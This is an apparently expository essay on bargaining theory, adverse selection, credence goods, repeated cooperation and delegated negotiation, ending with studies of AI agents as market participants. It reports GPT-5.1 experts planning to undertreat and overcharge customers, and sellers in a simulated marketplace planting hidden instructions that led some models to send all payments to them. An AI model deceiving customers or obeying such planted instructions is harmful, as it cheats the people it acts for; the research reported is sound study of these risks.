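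Nash's solution differs from the best outcome when one feature matters more than another. In Neth's example with constant returns, where x + y cannot exceed 5 and true value is x + 2y, the best outcome puts everything into y, for a true value of 10. Nash's solution, with no deal again at zero, gives 2.5 to each, for a true value of 7.5. It would give the same split if true value were x + 100y, because changing the unit of one party's utility doesn't affect it. True value, however, depends on how much the features are worth relative to each other. It can be right to give a feature nothing, even though a party that gets nothing from an agreement may have a fair complaint.

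A further problem is that it isn't obvious where to set the disagreement point, which is what each feature gets if bargaining fails. If each feature keeps its present level, bargaining protects whatever imbalance already exists. Suppose the world starts with 4 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, under the same resource limit as before. Nash's solution can't reduce either feature below its starting level, so it gives about 4.1 units of happiness and 1.5 of beauty, with a true value of about 5.6. Giving up some happiness for beauty would raise true value to 6.64. Neth's conditions allow such trade-offs, so they are weaker than requiring every feature's consent.

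Finally, Nash's solution has to give a real party something because that party can refuse a deal that gives it nothing, but a value such as beauty has no way to refuse. If a department neglects the originality of its research, nobody will object unless somebody there values originality and notices that it is declining.

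## Trade when only one side can judge value

A buyer who can't judge something may still learn about it from the seller's behaviour. If the seller knows how good it is and will sell it at a given price, it is probably worse than average. Buyers who ignore this tend to overpay, but when buyers allow for it, trades that would benefit both sides may not happen.

### The market for used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when only the seller can judge quality. People who buy a new car don't know whether it is a good one or a "lemon", but after driving it for a while they have a fair idea. Buyers of used cars can't tell the difference, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who tend to keep them. Akerlof suggests that this is why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it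 leaves the showroom.

In Akerlof's used-car model, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would create value. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, and those cars have an average quality of 0.5. They are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who can't tell them apart and so won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners who value their cars at more than that stop selling, and the remaining cars are worth only about 0.56 on average to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, the cars for sale are worth an average of 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

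Economists call this *adverse selection*, because the price attracts the sellers buyers least want to deal with. In the model, it eliminates a gain of 0.5 per car. Akerlof counts this loss among the costs of dishonesty. Someone who passes off a bad car as a good one harms both the buyer and the honest sellers whom buyers no longer believe.

The market collapses completely in this example because of the numbers chosen. If quality ranged only from 1 to 2, every owner would sell at a price of 2, and the average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer, so every car could be sold. Adverse selection does the most damage when the worst items are far worse than the best and the gains from trade are small by comparison.

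Akerlof applied the same reasoning to medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out, so the remaining customers cost more to insure and the premium has to rise again. He cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65. The gap fits the theory but doesn't establish it. He notes that group insurance was the most common kind and that people generally needed to be well enough to work to get it, so many may have lost their cover when they retired.

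Sellers can reduce the problem by offering a guarantee, which moves the risk to them, or by building a brand name, which disappointed customers can punish by not coming back. In other cases, only local knowledge helps. In Indian villages, moneylenders charged interest of 15% to 50% when the best rates at large city banks were 6% to 10%. Akerlof argues that a middleman who borrowed from a bank and undercut the moneylender would tend to attract the borrowers least likely to repay, because he would lack the moneylender's knowledge of the villagers.

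### The takeover problem

In 1985, William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published a version of this model as a problem for experimental subjects. A company is worth v to its owner, who knows v. The buyer knows only that v depends on the results of an oil exploration project, that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the company would be worth 1.5v under the buyer's management. The buyer makes a single offer b, and the owner accepts if b is at least v.

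Thaler reports that the typical subject reasons that the company is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to the buyer, so an offer in between should make money. But the owner accepts an offer of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to her. In that case it is worth an average of 30 to her and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. In general, if the owner accepts an offer of b, the company is worth an average of b/2 to her and 3b/4 to the buyer, who loses b/4 on average.

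| Offer | Chance that the owner accepts | Average worth to the buyer if she accepts | Average loss if she accepts | Average loss per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 60 | 60% | 45 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 100% | 75 | 25 | 25 |

The best offer is therefore zero, although selling the company would always create value, 25 on average.

More than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered something, and most offered between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little. Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll later tested whether practice would help. They gave the problem to 69 MBA students 20 times each, with money at stake, and told them after every round what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Five students learned to offer $1 or less. Thaler reports no sign of learning among the other 64, and the average offer rose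 over the last few rounds.

Professional experience may not help either. In another experiment that Thaler describes, managers of construction firms who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students in auctions where the lowest bid won. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own business but did not apply in the laboratory.

One possible explanation is that buyers don't think about the seller's reasons for accepting. Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the seller. Their subjects chose a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Bids were lower than in the earlier experiments but still averaged between 29 and 39, depending on the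 version. Only 8% to 40% of bids were zero, with a higher share when the instructions were more detailed.

Charness and Levin then simplified the problem so that each card was worth either 0 or 99, and restated the possible bids as lotteries. A bid of 99, for example, became an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. About 80% of subjects now chose correctly. Most people can therefore see that the gamble is bad once somebody describes it. The hard part seems to be working out in advance what a successful bid would mean.

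Bidding is sometimes better than staying out. When Charness and Levin used values from 20 to 119, the best bid was 40, which earned an average profit of about 1 per attempt. But in a real market with these values, most of the possible gains from trade would still be lost. A buyer offering 40 would get only about a fifth of the companies, so trade would create an average value of about 3 per offer, out of a possible 35.

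Actual takeovers show a similar pattern. According to Thaler, shareholders of acquired companies make significant profits, while the buyers gain little or nothing. The economist Richard Roll attributed this to overconfident buyers, who bid whenever their own estimate is higher than the market price. This is consistent with the experiments but doesn't show that buyers make the same mistake as the students.

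### When each side knows its own value

In the takeover problem, the owner knows something about what the company is worth to the buyer. Often the seller has no such knowledge. For example, the owner of a painting and a potential buyer each know how much they like it, and neither would change their mind on hearing what the other thinks. Each can judge perfectly how good any deal is for them, but doesn't know the worst price the other would accept.

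Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some worthwhile trades must fail even then. If both sides must expect not to lose by taking part and nobody outside contributes money, no bargaining rules can ensure that the painting changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem applies whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible.

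Both sides can gain by misstating their values. A seller who claims a high value gets a better price if the sale goes through, as does a buyer who claims a low one. Rules can reward honesty, but they require a subsidy. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that subsidy must be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from ideal trade.

For this case, Myerson and Satterthwaite also identified the best rules that need no subsidy. Each side names a price, and they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the painting at 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they trade. If the seller valued it at 0.5, he would ask for about 0.58 and they would not trade, even though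 the buyer values it more.

Under these formulas, trade occurs only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades go ahead, but these offer the largest gains, so they capture 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Even a fixed price of 0.5 would capture 75%. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information of this kind eliminates at most half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

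In the takeover problem, by contrast, a rational buyer makes no offer, so all the gains from trade are lost. At least in these examples, it is much more damaging for a party not to know what a deal is worth to itself than not to know what it is worth to the other side.

The theorem has exceptions. If the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3, the buyer values it more only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

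### Services that the buyer cannot check

The buyer of a car or a company finds out sooner or later what it is worth. A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A patient whose tooth has stopped hurting may never learn whether she needed a crown or whether a filling would have been enough. The dentist both advises her and sells her the treatment, and could cheat her in three ways:

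- *Undertreatment*: providing a cheap treatment that doesn't solve the problem.
- *Overtreatment*: providing an expensive treatment when a cheap one would have worked.
- *Overcharging*: providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

Erlei and Meub (2026) set out a standard model of such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Half of the customers have a small problem and half have a big one. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead walk away and keep 1.6. The table shows what happens if several selfish experts compete and everyone reasons perfectly.

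| Rule | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | What the expert does | Customer's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 3 | Always undertreats big problems and overcharges | 2 | 1 |
| Customers can see which treatment they got | 3 | 7 | Treats and charges honestly | 5 | 1 |
| Experts must solve the problem | Any | 5 | Treats correctly but overcharges | 5 | 1 |

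The second row, *verifiability*, depends on the mark-ups. At prices of 3 and 7, the expert makes 1 on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At 4 and 7, the cheap treatment would be more profitable, and at 3 and 8 the expensive one would be. Customers can therefore judge the expert's incentives instead of the treatment. But they have to know the expert's costs, and the expert has to be honest when cheating would bring no extra profit.

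*Liability*, in the last row, doesn't require customers to know any of this. Experts still overcharge, but that only moves money from customers to experts. Its weakness is that somebody has to be able to establish that the expert failed to solve the problem, and Erlei and Meub point out that fraud and negligence are often impossible to prove.

In theory, repeat business doesn't keep a selfish expert honest if both sides know which visit will be the last. The expert has no reason to be honest on that visit, and customers expect this. Honesty on the second-to-last visit therefore can't earn their trust, so the expert has no reason to be honest then either, and the same argument applies to every earlier visit.

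In 2011, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter reported tests of these predictions in laboratory markets with human subjects. The table gives Erlei and Meub's summary of their results for competing experts.

| Market | Customers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| No rule, customers could recognise experts | 85% | 64% | 14% |
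| Verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Verifiability, customers could recognise experts | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Without any rule, people were more honest than the theory predicts, but with verifiability they were much less honest than it predicts. Erlei and Meub conclude from these results that verifiability strongly improves human markets, but experts still undertreated more than a third of big problems in the best of the four markets. They also report that liability solves the problem of customers staying away, for both humans and AI systems. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) likewise describes high and sustained activity under liability as a consistent finding.

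Erlei and Meub cite field studies that also found widespread overcharging and undertreatment outside the laboratory. In one of them, published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Sutter found that sellers were more dishonest with insured customers, presumably because customers who aren't paying have less reason to question the bill.

### AI systems as experts and customers

Erlei and Meub ran the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the customers. Some experts had no stated goal. Others had instructions to care only about their own payoff, about fairness, or about the total payoff of expert and customer.

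In markets with a single visit and no rule, the selfish experts and those with no stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers avoided both groups, as well as the fair-minded experts. Only experts who cared about the total payoff attracted customers, by charging so little that they lost money. With a liability rule, every customer bought.

With verifiability, experts with no stated goal charged an average of 4 and 7, which makes undertreatment more profitable. Every customer bought, although they could expect to gain only 1 by buying and 1.6 by walking away. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9, which gives equal mark-ups and should have reassured customers, but no customers bought. They were right to be suspicious, because the selfish experts planned to cheat anyway.

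Over 16 rounds, customers began to buy once competition had brought prices down, but they did little to punish cheating. AI experts instructed to be selfish planned to undertreat at least 97% of big problems in every version, and those given no goal planned to undertreat at least 87%. Those instructed to value fairness or the total payoff planned to undertreat less than 13%. The AI experts' dishonesty depended almost entirely on the goal in their instructions, whereas dishonesty among people was common but far from universal.

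Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability lowered total income in some of these markets, but this finding is less certain. Where experts had no stated goal and customers could not recognise them, the reported prices and incomes imply that about 63% of the treated problems were small without verifiability and only about 40% with it. Both figures should have been close to half. These experts nearly always gave the cheap treatment, which solves only small problems, so luck could explain the difference in income. If the shares had been equal, total income would have been slightly higher with verifiability.

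These results come from one model playing a simple game, so they are weak evidence about how AI agents would behave in a real market. The effect of the stated goal fits with an earlier experiment by Erlei that included human customers. Human experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI system whose objective customers could see. As with equal mark-ups, this let customers assess what the expert was trying to do even though they could not assess the service. When customers could not see the objective, they trusted AI experts less than human ones.

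### When it helps that nobody knows

Two sides can still trade when neither can judge value. Suppose the owner in the takeover problem hasn't seen the results of the exploration either. She expects the company to be worth 50 to her, the buyer expects it to be worth 75 to him, and a price of 62.5 gives each of them an expected gain of 12.5. The buyer's reasoning, which loses money against an informed owner, is now correct. Akerlof shows that the car market also works if buyers and sellers share the same estimates of each car's quality, even if those estimates are uncertain.

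This kind of trade is fragile because each side would like to know more than the other. If the owner secretly learned v, she could refuse to sell whenever the company was worth more than 62.5 to her. On average, she would gain about 7 more than before, and the buyer would lose about 10 instead of gaining 12.5. A buyer who suspected this would offer nothing, and the whole expected gain of 25 would disappear. Both sides could therefore be better off if neither could investigate. The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström have made a similar argument about financial assets that trade easily because nobody examines them closely.

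Insurance can depend on shared ignorance too, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer had argued earlier. If Ana and Ben, the farmers in the example of Bewley's theory, both think wet and dry years are equally likely, they will agree to even out their harvests at 100 tonnes each. But if both hear a perfect forecast before they agree, the one who will harvest 120 tonnes will refuse. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 120 or 80 tonnes, which they value only as much as a certain 98. If Ana alone hears the forecast, Ben should refuse as well, because she will agree only when he would have to give her part of his harvest.

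The forecast does harm here because the farmers can use it only for bargaining. If it also told them which crop to plant, and this raised every harvest by 5%, each would have the equivalent of about 103 tonnes without any insurance, compared with the 100 they would get from insuring each other without the forecast.

Trade can even work better when people don't know their own tastes. *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) treats what traders know as something a designer could choose. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the seller and, independently, anything from 50 to 150 to the buyer. If neither has seen it, they expect values of 50 and 100 and can always trade at 75, for an average gain of 50. If each privately learns their own value first, the best possible trading rules give an average gain of about 47, calculated using Myerson and Satterthwaite's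 method. Inspecting the painting would be worthwhile only if both could be relied on to report their values honestly, because they could then trade exactly when the buyer values it more, for an average gain of 52.

In all of these examples, both sides are ignorant of the same things but can still form an expectation. If they can't form one, shared ignorance doesn't help them trade. When Ana and Ben thought the chance of a wet year could be anything from 35% to 65%, neither knew more than the other, but under Bewley's rule they could not agree on any exchange. The owner and the buyer would be in a similar position if neither could estimate the exploration's chance of success, because the price of 62.5 depends on estimating that the company is worth 50 on average to one of them and 75 to the other.

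## Continuing cooperation and delegated negotiation

Unlike the parties to a single sale, partners who expect to deal with each other again can respond to how the last exchange went, which gives each a reason to treat the other well. But they can reward good treatment and punish bad treatment only if they can tell which they received. They also need to judge results in roughly the same way, because a partner who thought he had done good work will probably see a punishment as an attack.

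### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds.

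A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players earn 3 each in every round. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that tit-for-tat did best in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments.

Suppose that each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong. After one mistaken defection, the partner retaliates, and the two take turns defecting until the next mistake, averaging 2.5 points each per round. Mutual cooperation returns if that mistake turns a defection into cooperation, but if it turns cooperation into a defection, both players keep defecting until another mistake. These two mistakes are equally likely, so in the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Rarer mistakes delay this decline but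 don't change the long-run average.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If each player overlooks one defection in four, a run of retaliation lasts about four rounds instead of about 50, and the average rises to 2.96. But too much forgiveness lets players gain by defecting. A player who defects once gains 2, then earns 0 instead of 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. The expected loss is 2.25 if the partner forgives one defection in four, which is more than the gain, but only 1.5 if the partner forgives half of them.

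### Seeing a move and judging a result

A player can find out what a partner did by watching the move or by looking at the result. For example, a player who cooperated and earned 0 instead of 3 knows that the partner defected. Baumann proposes an AI agent that roughly mirrors how cooperative its partner is, and considers estimating this from either the partner's actions or the rewards the agent receives. Either method can therefore work without the other, but a player who can't judge results must already have agreed with the partner which moves count as cooperation.

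Suppose two laboratories analyse each other's data. If laboratory A can test B's conclusions in its next experiment, it will soon know whether B cooperated, even if it can't see how carefully B worked. A more detailed record won't help A judge B's work if A can already see every step but can't tell whether B's method suits the problem.

In either case, A might have to guess whether B cooperated. Suppose A cooperates if it judges that B cooperated last time, defects otherwise, and is right with probability r. B averages 3r by always cooperating, 5 − 4r by always defecting and (4 + r)/2 by alternating. Cooperating is B's best policy only if A is right more than 80% of the time. If A is right half the time, B averages 1.5 by always cooperating and 3 by always defecting.

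If A can't see what B did, an audit can make A's judgement more accurate, and both laboratories would probably accept its findings. But an auditor may be no better than A at judging what the work is worth. If A can't judge that, it never learns which of its past judgements were right, so it can't estimate r and doesn't know how much to forgive. Reputation won't help if outsiders can't judge the work either. Baumann notes that reputations support cooperation only when they are accurate and widely known enough.

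The laboratories could instead reward something visible, such as how quickly each returns its analyses. They would then interpret results in the same way, but they would shift their effort towards speed, as in the multitask model. They could keep cooperating perfectly by this measure while exchanging worthless analyses.

### Pay that depends on private opinions

Employers often base pay on an opinion that no court could check. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) models an employer and a worker who each form a private opinion of the work. Their contract can depend only on the opinions they report.

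Suppose the worker will work hard for a possible bonus of 10. If the employer pays it only when she says she is satisfied, she can save money by lying. The worker would always say the work was good if his word were enough. In *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay*, MacLeod (1999) found that the best contract pays a bonus when the employer is satisfied, and makes her pay a penalty when she is dissatisfied but the worker thinks the work was good. The penalty can't go to the worker, or he would always disagree with her, so the money has to be lost to both of them.

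The table assumes that each of them has a good opinion of the work half the time.

| How often they agree | Penalty needed | Average loss to penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 3.33 |

At 80% agreement, a satisfied employer who lies saves 10 but has an 80% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must be at least 12.5 to keep her honest. She is honestly dissatisfied half the time, and the worker honestly disagrees in a fifth of those cases, so they lose 12.5 a tenth of the time even though nobody has lied or shirked.

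Few employers literally destroy money, so economists usually interpret the penalty as conflict that is costly to the employer, such as a strike or a resignation. MacLeod also found that pay varies less under the best contract than it would if performance could be verified.

Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, corrected parts of the theory. MacLeod had argued that if the worker received everything the employer paid, the reports from the worker and employer would only divide a fixed sum, so the worker would expect the same pay however hard he worked. Chen and colleagues point out that effort can change what each side expects from that division. They prove that a loss is unavoidable when each opinion is either good or bad and the two opinions are positively correlated. In their example with unrelated opinions, the best contract has no loss.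 It pays the worker 100 if the two reports match and nothing if they don't, and neither side can gain by lying because the other is equally likely to report either opinion. This exception probably matters little in practice, since two people rarely have unrelated opinions of the same work.

MacLeod's best-known result is that the worker's pay should depend only on the employer's opinion. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail when there are more than two possible opinions, even if the worker's opinion adds nothing to what the employer knows. With two possible opinions, the result holds if the employer's information is precise enough relative to the worker's. If the worker is the better judge, the employer's cost may instead have to depend only on what the worker reports. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) finds that contracts are much more complex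 to design for expert agents such as doctors and financial advisers, who often sell credence goods.

A long relationship gives the parties other options. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work showed that simple repeated arrangements can produce efficient effort if both sides see the same signal of performance. In a model William Fuchs published in 2007, only the employer sees the output. The best contract in that model pays a fixed wage and gives no feedback, but the employer dismisses the worker if performance over a long enough period is too poor. Lucas Maestri later found that this arrangement approaches full efficiency as the parties become more patient, whereas bonuses backed by the worker's right to quit after a disagreement do not. Partners who can't agree about each piece of work may therefore do better to judge a longer period as a whole.

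The same kind of costly conflict can also occur in markets. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price. A low price could mean that demand is weak or that someone has cheated. If the members ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable, so they respond to low prices with a price war, even though nobody in the model cheats.

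In all these models, somebody's information must depend on what the other party did. If the worker's effort affects neither his own opinion nor the employer's, no bonus based on those opinions can motivate him, however large the penalty for disagreement.

### Delegation games

People often negotiate through an agent, such as a lawyer or an AI system. The outcome then depends on how well each agent serves the person it represents and how well the agents deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats these as separate problems. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' scores for the journeys differ from what the journeys are worth to their passengers.

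| First car's route | Second car's route | Cars' scores | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers average 2.5. If the first car took the beachfront road, the passengers would average 5, and each would get the best outcome available to them.

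Better cooperation between the cars would not guarantee this. The cars would get the highest combined score by taking different roads, and that score would be the same whichever car took which road. But the passengers average 5 with one assignment and 3 with the other.

Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment*: how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, after removing differences in the zero and unit of their utility functions.
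- *Individual capability*: how close the agent comes to its best possible response to what the others do, by its own preferences.
- *Collective alignment*: how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group of agents.
- *Collective capability*: how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents manage to close.

When both cars take the autobahn, each has an individual capability of 1, because neither could score more by switching. Their collective capability is 0, because they do no better than the only equilibrium. Individual alignment is about 0.24 for the first car and 0.90 for the second, under the version of the alignment measure used in the paper's experiments.

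Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so improving one may not improve the others. Even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and individually capable, the principals can lose almost all the available welfare, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In some games, very small errors by individual agents also compound into a huge loss.

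If the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both individually and collectively, they reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. Total welfare may still be lower than it could be, because the agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, and an agent whose utility scale exaggerates its principal's interests gets too much weight in that sum.

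In simulations of small random games, welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to small games being easy to coordinate in. They also found that alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from limited data, because measuring capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't.

Their method for estimating alignment needs data on what outcomes are worth to the principals. This is a reasonable requirement for a passenger who can compare two journeys. But a principal who can't judge the outcomes can't provide that data, so nobody can use the method to check whether the agent is acting in that principal's interests.

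### Several optimisers at once

Proxies can also fail because several parties are optimising in the same environment. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, David Manheim lists five ways this can happen.

*Accidental steering* can happen without bad intentions. In the earlier example where x units of sugar a day benefit a person's health by 10x − x², a relative who gives a child 6 units does 24 units of good. If two relatives each do this without knowing about the other, the child gets 12 units and the total benefit is −24. Each relative followed a rule that works well when only one person gives sugar. *Coordination failure* occurs when parties with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by trying to do the same thing in conflicting ways.

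The other three involve opponents. In *adversarial misalignment*, an opponent looks for situations that the victim's model of the world handles badly, as a chess program may choose the openings its opponent plays worst. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews. In *goal co-option*, it changes what the victim is trying to achieve, for example by tampering with the system the victim runs on.

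Manheim calls the list tentative and has not turned it into formal models, but it shows why testing a negotiating agent on its own is not enough. An agent whose proxy works well in tests may meet an opponent that searches for cases where the proxy fails, or a market that other agents have pushed into unfamiliar conditions.

### AI agents that shop for simulated customers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents on behalf of customers. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, so they know the true value of every purchase. A customer values an order at twice its average price if the business meets every requirement, and at nothing otherwise. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average and the customer wants live music. Buying it for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off if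 there is music and $18 worse off if there isn't.

When a search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total value for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, and worse still as the number of search results increased. Going from three results to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

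Most of the models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. They also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first. In a market like this, a business could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its offer.

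Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting interests, because every shopping agent had instructions to maximise its customer's gain. In delegation-game terms, the problem was mainly individual capability. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Because the customers were invented, the experiment could not test whether people notice a bad purchase.

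### Whether people notice a worse deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had a $100 budget. Claude agents then negotiated without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already had.

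Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants did not know about this difference.

In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These price estimates could overstate the advantage if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

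Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

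Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weak evidence either way. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for a statistically significant result. If 60% of people in general preferred their Opus results, a test of this size would detect that preference only about 15% of the time. The participants were also volunteers from a single company.

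People can fail to notice a worse price and still be able to judge whether a deal is good for them. The participants presumably knew whether they would rather have the bicycle or $38, and may have been right that selling it was a good deal, but they didn't know how much more another agent could have got. The lower price moved $27 from the seller to the buyer without reducing their combined gain, whereas both sides could have lost out when a weaker agent failed to make a deal.

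People who use such agents outside an experiment would probably find it even harder to notice. The participants saw what they would have bought and sold in all four markets before ranking their results, whereas an ordinary seller whose agent got $38 would never see the $65.

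## Escalation when agreements fail

A seller who dislikes the price offered for a bicycle can usually keep the bicycle. That fallback is secure only if the buyer can't steal or damage the bicycle after the talks fail. In many disputes, each side can make having no deal worse for the other and use that power to demand a better deal.

### Threats that move the disagreement point

Nash's original solution took the disagreement point as fixed. Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The result of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there.

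In the earlier example, A and B can split 100, and no deal is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Suppose that if they fail to agree, A could also spend 10 to do 20 units of damage to B, and B could spend 10 to do 40 to A.

| Who threatens damage | No deal is worth (A, B) | Agreed split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60, 20 | 70, 30 |
| A only | 50, 0 | 75, 25 |
| B only | 20, 10 | 55, 45 |
| Both | 10, −10 | 60, 40 |

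If the parties care only about money, A's share is 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2, where d is what each gets without a deal. Making a threat therefore increases a party's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Both threats here meet that condition, so both parties make them and agree on 60 and 40. Neither party suffers any damage, but if they failed to agree, they would now get a combined total of 0 instead of 80.

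Threats also give each party more to judge. Nash's theory requires a number for how much each party values the result of every possible pair of strategies, including pairs that lead to conflict.

The theory's main weakness is that carrying out a threat is often irrational once talks have failed. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. By Nash's method she could get $4,750, because without a deal she would have $9,500 and Bob would have nothing. But if Bob refuses to pay, destroying his money costs her $500 and gains her nothing, so he may not believe her threat.

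Nash assumes that the parties are committed to their threats, but Mao (*Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, 1993) points out that commitment is voluntary in principle. Houba and Bolt (*Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, 1997) modelled the talks as alternating offers and had to add assumptions to recover the standard results. Abreu and Pearce (*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, 2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

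### Boundaries that protect a fallback

Critch also starts from the fact that the disagreement point can move. Someone who receives an unacceptable threat during business talks may have the other person arrested, whereas they would have gone home if the talks had failed in the ordinary way. A fixed "walk-away price" makes sense only if each side can safely leave the talks.

Critch proposes that boundaries provide this safety. Besides skin, fences and national borders, his examples include cell membranes, the firewall around a computer network and the lasting separation of two social groups. Social norms protect some boundaries too. In many workplaces, for example, an employee who wants to hug his boss has to ask first. To find the fallback in a particular negotiation, Critch suggests asking three questions:

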